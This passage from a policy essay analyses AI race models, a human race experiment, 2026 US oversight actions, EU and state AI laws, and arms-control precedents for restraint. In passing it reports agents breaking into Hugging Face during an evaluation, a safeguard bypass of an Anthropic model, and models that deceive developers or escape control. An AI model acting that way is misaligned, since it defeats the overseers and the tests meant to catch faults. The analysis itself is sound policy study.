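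Risk compensation also appears in Gan's model, though it is weaker than in the model of states. If every laboratory raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories also race faster. When safety research becomes more productive, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The laboratories give back only part of the gain because they can change their speed by small amounts. Gan's model is a better guide to ordinary work on model safety than a model in which a government suddenly switches to a weapon it had avoided.

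### How people behave in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round, each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

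*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the payments in full. The winner received 100 points, or each player received 50 if they tied, and the average race lasted nine rounds. These rules let us calculate what a player should expect to earn if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both Safe | Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
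|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, Safe is the better choice against a Safe rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, Unsafe is better at every level of risk, even when it leaves both players with 7 points instead of 59.

The players behaved much as this would suggest. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. For players who were level with their rival and had just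 chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect was statistically significant only if the analysis included each player's first move. Players who were ahead and had just chosen Unsafe did not become more careful. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

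In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who took the risks, so it cannot test Tan's claim that states would ignore a catastrophe that hit them both. No one played as the head of a company that answers to investors or a government that answers to voters. The experiment does give some support to models in which racers respond to one another's risks, and it suggests that early restraint might encourage further restraint.

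Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, and the models' strategies differed. Some models could state the rules but failed to keep track of the score, and their choices could change when the game was reworded without being changed. Such tests are therefore a poor substitute for studying the people who run firms and governments.

### Which results hold up

The models differ most in what the winner gets and what the racers know about each other.

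| | Armstrong and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Tan | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | The first successful AI | A decisive strategic advantage | Almost everything goes to the winner | Half of the industry's final value |
| Enmity | From 0 to 1 | Between 0 and 1 | No separate figure; the loser gets almost nothing | None beyond losing the prize |
| Who suffers a disaster | Every team | Both states; in one version, mainly the state that caused it | Both states equally | Every laboratory |
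| Number of racers | Any number | Two, with versions for more | Two | Usually three |
| Knowledge of rivals | None, partial or complete | Each state sees the other's progress | Each expects the other to race | Each takes the others' speed into account |
| Outside enforcement | None | None | None at first; later, penalties or a shared prize | None in the race; a common rule for comparison |

In all of the models, racers who act alone take more risk the worse losing is compared with winning, whether the loss is a market or a war. This is why sharing the prize or reducing hostility helps in every model that includes the possibility. In the models of firms, a limit on every firm also helps much more than a limit on one.

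Most of the models also predict that risk rises with the number of racers, but this result is less certain. There is the exception for teams that know only their own capability, and Gan finds that each laboratory may slow down as others join if every new laboratory adds a risk of its own. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Other conclusions change with the assumptions. A longer lead makes the leader safer in the simplest model, but can make a hostile follower more reckless. A larger potential disaster makes racers more careful if the less careful racer is more likely to cause it, but has no effect if the risk is the same whoever wins. Safety research helps in Gan's model but can do harm in the model of states. Anyone who cites a race model for one of these claims should explain why its assumptions fit AI.

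Nobody has measured the most important inputs. There is no estimate of enmity on a common scale for either firms or states, and a politician's speech about winning is weak evidence of it because the speech may be meant for voters. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but below about 12% no contest could make the laboratories in Gan's model race as fast as the model assumes. Gan plausibly answers that the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates, but does not give a number.

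Some of the other inputs would be easier to estimate. In Gan's model, a laboratory with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize, and economists could compare that with how customers have moved between AI companies after new releases. Developers could also help estimate how much a month of delay improves safety, because they have records of how many serious faults each round of testing found and how many came back after a fix. Researchers could use those records to express a lead of seven weeks or seven months in the units the models use.

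## How far governments can slow their own AI firms

In the race models, a limit on every firm lowers the risk far more than restraint by one firm does. People who see state rivalry as the main pressure assume that a government could impose such a limit on its own firms if it wanted to. In June 2026 the US government delayed releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, which showed that it can hold back an AI model. It has not yet made a binding rule that slows all its frontier developers together.

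### What each tool can do

Governments have several tools that could give developers more correction time.

| Tool | How it could add correction time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release review | Officials test a model before the public gets it, and the developer repairs what they find | Does not cover models that a developer uses internally |
| Audit | Outsiders look for missed faults and check that the developer did the tests it promised | Adds no time unless somebody can act on the findings |
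| Liability | A developer that must pay for harm gains less by releasing early | Courts act after the harm |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release a model without a permit, so all developers wait | Officials may grant permits for political reasons |
| Procurement terms | A government refuses to buy a model until it passes certain tests | Covers only firms that want the contract |
| Emergency production powers | A government orders firms to report on their models or change what they produce | Mainly meant to speed production up |

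A government measure relieves commercial pressure on a developer only if it also covers the developer's competitors. If one developer has to wait for a review and its competitors do not, it has a reason to save time elsewhere.

The stage at which a rule applies also matters. A release review would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's breach in September, but a licence for training or an audit of the sandbox might have helped.

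Liability gives developers a reason to lengthen their own schedules, as in the earlier example of skipped tests. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the largest risks.

In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Congress had passed the act, the main US emergency production law, in 1950 to supply the military during the Korean War. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers also had to notify the government before training such a model, but Biden's order did not require them to wait. President Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

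### The review that Trump would not sign

The Trump administration was dismissive of AI safety policy when it took office. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers would show the government their most capable models before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one version allowed up to 90 days for this review and that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

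Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have run classified tests, and security testers in sectors such as finance and healthcare would have had early access to the models. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that agencies had needed a lot of "hand holding" from the companies in earlier tests but now felt ready to test a model themselves. An independent test would be more likely to find a fault that the developer had missed.

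Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly changed Trump's mind with a different argument. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, citing the Washington Post, reports that they told him the review could slow a technology that had become integral to the US economy. Officials were surprised, partly because Sacks had earlier said he could accept the order. Politico also reported that Trump rejected the order after speaking to Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential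 science advisory council. Much of this comes from anonymous insiders, but the Washington Post and Politico independently report that Sacks was involved.

Trump's officials also split into three camps, according to a Politico account summarised in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Sacks favoured innovation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily show new models to the government.

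### Whether the draft was ever mandatory

News reports differ on whether the draft would have been mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the earlier draft as "90-day mandatory testing". Engadget writes that the order would originally have required companies to share their models, and that officials made it voluntary before the planned signing. CNN, Politico, the New York Times and several of CyberScoop's sources describe the May version as voluntary.

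The White House never released that draft, as CBS News points out, so outsiders cannot check the text to see whether the review was voluntary. The version Trump refused to sign almost certainly let companies decline the review. An earlier compulsory version may have existed, which would explain why accounts differ, but there is little evidence for it.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 12 days later. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". A clause bars the use of this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. The order does not empower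 officials to stop a launch, nor does it require developers to fix the faults officials find.

The order appears to cut the review from 90 days to 30, but the real difference is less clear because both figures are maximums and the two periods end at different points. The draft's 90 days ended at public release, according to news reports. The signed order's 30 days end at release to trusted partners, though many summaries, including Crowell & Moring's, say they end at public release. Partners may have a model for weeks before the public does, as they did with Mythos, and the order leaves the timing of public release to the developer, so the whole wait could still reach 90 days.

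The review also covers only threats to computer networks, such as a model that writes unusually good attack software, so a model that deceives its developers might not qualify for it. The order is therefore better suited to protecting networks from a new model than to correcting the model itself.

Agencies finished the detailed framework in August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only selected companies would know its contents, and the White House had not published it by 10 September. Critics told Fortune that this secrecy could favour the leading companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A smaller developer cannot plan its tests around rules it has not seen. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how long reviews take or whether anyone fixes the problems found.

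### Two releases held back without a new law

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for every customer. The department relied on export controls, which let the government restrict foreign access to technology that could harm national security.

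Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the few flaws found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

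The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Eighteen days is long enough for one round of safety iteration at the illustrative pace. It is unclear how much Anthropic corrected in that time, since it denied that officials had found a serious fault.

OpenAI had a shorter delay. At the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June instead of releasing it openly. Sam Altman called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

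The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, reasons that OpenAI could hardly ignore a request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. That inference is reasonable, though OpenAI described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government. The think tank also fears that a president could use unpublished rules to favour a company in which he or his family had invested.

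The two delays show that the executive branch can hold back a finished model quickly, without a new law. But it acted against one company at a time, so Anthropic's competitors could go on selling their models while its two newest were offline. Anthropic also had no warning, so it could not have planned useful tests for the period. A published review of fixed length would create less uncertainty and probably allow more time for correction, even if it were shorter than 18 days.

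### Laws that bind every developer

The EU, several US states and members of Congress have adopted or proposed rules that apply to all the large developers in a market.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who could hold back a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August | The European Commission, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Nobody; the state can seek fines |
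| House FRONTIER Act | Bill | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal to lawmakers | A federal judge |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents and evaluate the models itself. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

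The powers in the EU's AI Act come closest to a common rule because they cover US and Chinese developers alike. A developer that wants European customers has to meet the same duties as its competitors, so careful testing puts it at less of a disadvantage. However, the Act sets no minimum number of days for tests. A developer can also delay a model only in Europe and release it elsewhere first, in which case competition continues at the same pace. The correction time the Act adds therefore depends on how much the European market is worth to a developer.

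California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. This makes it harder for a company to shorten its tests unnoticed, because it would have to break or rewrite a public document. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to the Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul, 2026).

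New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents. Illinois requires outside audits, which could catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it. The main threat to these laws is federal action. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect developers from differing state rules, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted efforts to override the states.

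Congress had not passed an AI law by October. That month Anthropic confirmed that it was showing lawmakers a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, publish information about the results and let independent evaluators examine the models. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

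According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a suspension would require the model to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. None of the summer's break-ins caused harm on that scale, but a judge would also have to consider what a model might do next.

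The bill would also stop every other federal agency or official from suspending a model, which would rule out another directive like the one in June. Anthropic has an interest in that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* adds that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. Support from both parties makes a federal law more plausible than it was in 2025.

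### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

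On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces how it will introduce controls, including some to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
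- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The Accord's advantage over the June directive is that it covers competitors at the same time. Its controls also address the kind of fault behind the summer's break-ins. But nobody can take a company to court for missing a date, and none of the published dates requires anyone to delay a model. If an auditor found a serious fault a week before a launch, the company would decide whether to wait, with its competitors' schedules in mind. Auditors could still make a difference by publishing their findings, because customers and legislators could then see which companies had launched anyway.

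### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its power over a firm to remove safety limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the US military used its Claude models in classified systems. The company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop the limits.

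In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon exclude its products from military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. It was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

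The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind it refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also thought that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views on safety. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice.

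Anthropic's limits concerned how the Pentagon used a model, so the dispute did not directly shorten any test. Such limits can still protect the time available to correct mistakes. If Claude is not yet reliable enough to control a weapon without a person in charge, a ban on that use gives Anthropic time to improve it. Lifting the ban would put the model to work before it is ready.

The ruling may also affect how developers correct their models. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and the court found that concern reasonable. That concern is fair, because a soldier would consider a system faulty if it stopped working in combat.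 But developers often correct dangerous behaviour by training a model to refuse certain requests. A developer that wants military contracts now has to consider whether such a correction will count as a risk.

Commercial competition strengthened the Pentagon's position. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. A government can more easily reject one firm's limits when another firm is ready to supply it.

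On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the second law, but the California court's injunction blocks the designation under the first.

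### State rivalry or lobbying

Trump's explanation for cancelling the May ceremony supports the view that state rivalry limits what a government will do at home. He thought that even a voluntary review might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, similarly stressed that America must lead the world in AI without unnecessary regulation. On this reading, US officials have the power to slow every developer but will not use it while they fear that China will not slow down too.

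The argument about China was weak in this case. If ChinaTalk is right about release delays, the review would have barely shortened the US lead. Even if a 90-day review had shortened a seven-month lead by the full 90 days, more than half of the lead would have remained. The president may have believed the argument and acted on it anyway, but its weakness is a reason to look for other explanations.

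Lobbying is the most obvious domestic obstacle. Two of the people who reportedly persuaded Trump run companies that develop frontier models, and they talked about the US economy. Some companies had asked for a shorter review, and the order signed 12 days after the cancelled ceremony gave them one. China's position can hardly have changed in that time. The White House also gave a domestic reason for avoiding stricter oversight, warning of "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Firms and politicians could have made all these objections even if China had no AI industry.

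Domestic politics may have helped produce the order. Engadget suggests that Trump's change of course could reflect voters' anger about job losses and electricity bills.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a lobbyist will choose the argument that a president is most likely to accept. California is a partial test, since its governor hears from the same companies but is not responsible for national defence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, and a year later he signed the weaker SB 53. This suggests that compulsory testing can fail even where the government is not itself competing with China, although opponents of SB 1047 used the China argument too. The EU is a weaker test, because it has few frontier developers to lobby against a law and little prospect of leading the race, so both explanations predict stricter regulation there.

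State rivalry can also make a government more willing to restrict its firms. Hegseth's camp wanted tighter rules because it feared foreign adversaries, and the Commerce Department took two models offline to keep them from foreigners. Rivalry therefore seems to affect which limits a government chooses more than whether it imposes any. US officials acted fastest to control who could use a model and to remove limits on military use, and neither gave all developers more time to find and fix faults.

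The bills in Congress could provide better evidence. If, while relations with China remain tense, Congress requires every frontier developer to wait for a review, state rivalry is a smaller obstacle than Trump's remarks suggest. If the bills fail, legislators' stated reasons will be weak evidence, because a legislator swayed by the companies may still cite China. It would be more informative to track whether support for the bills rises when tension with China eases, and whether it falls when the companies spend more on lobbying.

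## Whether states can hold back together with no authority above them

Rival states have kept some arms agreements for decades with nobody to enforce them. This is evidence against the view, held by people who see state rivalry as the main pressure, that the United States and China cannot relieve it because no authority can make them both wait. A state may keep an agreement because it expects to lose more from a renewed race than it could gain by cheating. For AI, that balance depends largely on how soon each country would notice the other cheating.

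### How repeated dealings can replace an enforcer

Suppose two states agree to develop frontier AI more slowly, and each warns that it will permanently return to full speed if it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gains an advantage every month until its rival notices. After that both race, and the cheater is worse off every month than if the agreement had lasted.

Let *g* be the monthly gain from cheating, *k* the monthly loss once the race resumes, and *n* the number of months before the rival notices. Governments care more about the near future than the distant one, so each month counts for only a fraction δ, the *discount factor*, of the month before. Adding up the months gives:

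Gain before detection = *g* × (1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)

Loss after detection = *k* × δⁿ / (1 − δ)

Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the loss, which simplifies to

δⁿ ≥ *g* / (*g* + *k*)

For illustration, let the discount factor be 0.99, the monthly gain 3 and the monthly loss 1.

| Months before detection | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34 | 89 | Yes |
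| 28 | 74 | 75 | Yes, barely |
| 36 | 91 | 70 | No |

A state gains three times as much from a month of cheating as it loses from a month of renewed racing, so the agreement survives only because the race would last so long. This makes it fragile when leaders care little about the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agreement would hold only if the rival noticed cheating within five months. A president near the end of a term might discount the future that heavily, and so might a government that expects AI to settle the rivalry within a year or two. The threat of a renewed race would not deter a state that could win outright before its rival noticed.

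The size of the lead matters too. If both countries run at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month on the other every month. A Chinese programme seven months behind would draw level after 14 months, ignoring any effect of copying. If detection took 12 months, the US lead would have shrunk to one month, which Washington might consider far too little.

If states threaten to race permanently after any violation, a government that misreads a satellite image could start that race over a violation that never happened. Arms treaties therefore often set up a commission where one side can raise a suspicion and the other can answer it before either abandons the agreement.

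### What a government adds for firms

Firms can hold one another back in the same way, but a government can also inspect them and fine violators. Suppose a firm breaks a national pacing rule and its competitors never respond, so *k* is zero. With the same gain and discount factor, a fine of about 131 would deter the firm if detection took 36 months, but a fine of about 9 would be enough if inspectors found the violation within three months. The fine has to be large compared with the profit from breaking the rule, so California's limit of $1 million per violation is a problem.

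States can agree to inspections too. Inspections shorten the time a state can cheat undetected, but the penalty for cheating has to come from the rival's response or from other countries.

### Rivals that watch each other

The earlier race models mostly describe racers who act alone. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University published two models in 2026 in which rivals observe and respond to each other. The rivals are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

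*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

In the model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading technology advances. If its rival made no further progress, a firm would continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeded the chance of disaster over the same period. It would continue if another month added 3% to its profits and a 2% chance of disaster, but stop if the figures were the other way round.

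If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. Competition can still take them further than a single firm would go, but it never makes them stop earlier.

If the delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped is long enough, both may race until the disaster happens, because neither can gain by stopping alone. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

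Restraint also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If this suspicion is strong, both race to disaster, and if it is moderate, they may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because a firm that expects to learn soon whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait. If detection becomes faster still, stopping first is safe again. Two governments that each promise to slow down once the other has done so could likewise keep waiting for each other.

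The second model, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *v*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, so two firms that advance exactly as fast as safety face no risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the danger of racing:

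| Danger of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *v*)(α − β) | Racing; the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *v*)α | Pacing; racing at all times no longer pays |

The lower limit depends on what the firms gain when they advance together, and the upper limit on what one gains by advancing alone. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and a firm acting safely moves at half of top speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But if its rival always races, a leader earns 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing immediately, a small difference that is enough to keep the race going.

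Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If safety research moved at nine tenths of top speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a smaller danger could be enough to sustain pacing. This differs from the models in which safer technology mainly encourages racers to take more risk. Expectations still matter because, between the limits, the same two firms can settle into either pacing or racing.

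Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its newest models until it deploys them. A firm that secretly races for *L* months gains a lead of *L*(1 − *v*) months before its rival can respond. If safe development runs at half the speed of racing (*v* = 1/2) and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is three months. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. If racing is dangerous enough, firms pace however long they can hide their models, and if it is too safe, firms race even if they can't hide their models.

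They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the hidden period. This is a good argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, but a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to give a US evaluator the same access, or a US laboratory a Chinese one. They also assume in this model that hidden systems pose no danger before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the first model, in which the danger comes from development itself, fits that case better.

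### Sharing technology with the country that is behind

In the earlier race models, sharing the prize makes racers more careful. States could share technology instead of profits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which leading states share technology with a laggard so that it has less reason to join the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

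An invented example shows why both sides might accept. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a race carries a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the leader has an 80% chance of winning. The leader can expect 56 from racing, and the laggard can expect 14. If the laggard stays out and the leader takes more time, the risk falls to 10% and the expected prize is 90. The leader can offer the laggard anything from 14 to 34, and both will do at least as well on average as in a race.

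A state that is behind might accept the leader's technology and race anyway. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI poses the same problem, because a model that helps Chinese hospitals might also help Chinese engineers build its successor. The leader would be safer sharing a model's benefits through a service it controls, but China would then depend on its rival for access.

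US policy is moving in the other direction. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

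### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that requires no trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its own survival and would sabotage the project. It might start with spying, move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally make physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance.

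They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the relationship between the great powers. They want governments to make it more stable by clarifying which actions would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined cooperation between the United States and China that relies partly on this threat.

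Sabotage would solve one problem with the repeated-play argument. A threat to race later does not deter a state that expects to win before its rival can carry out the threat, but destroying the state's data centre would take away the gain itself. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) raises the objection that the rival must still discover the project in time. Satellites may not detect a discovery that lets a laboratory do more with the same chips. A state could therefore start a needless conflict by attacking on weak evidence, or act too late by waiting for good evidence.

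The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether the same logic applies. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM would require a government to strike first, in peacetime, at a country that might have nuclear weapons of its own. A rival might doubt that any government would do this. If it believed the threat, it might hide its data centres or prepare to attack first.

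Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 suggests that sabotage can backfire. The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then put more resources into a secret weapons programme, which was harder to monitor. An AI developer that expected sabotage could similarly spread its work over several sites and keep copies of its model weights elsewhere.

A state threatened with sabotage might also hurry to finish before the attack came, which would leave less time for correction. Covert tampering could add faults that the developer's testers never looked for. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore more plausible as a way to discourage a conspicuous bid for dominance than as a way to give developers steady time to find and fix mistakes.

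### What rivals have been able to verify

The history of arms control is a better test than the models, because governments had to decide whether to keep real limits on weapons they valued. The four cases below differ mainly in how well each side could check whether the other was complying.

| Agreement | What the parties could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, from a distance | The three original parties stopped such tests but continued underground |
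| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | Almost nothing; it has no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile bases and destruction, through inspections on the ground | Both sides destroyed the banned missiles; the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| New START, in force from 2011 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons, through inspections and exchanges of data | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

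The test ban followed a looser arrangement that had failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests in 1958 without a treaty. In 1961, after preparing in secret, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and did so within days. The United States and Britain easily detected the explosions, but by then Soviet scientists had a head start.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain considered banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They therefore banned only the tests they could detect without inspections. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race,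 and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

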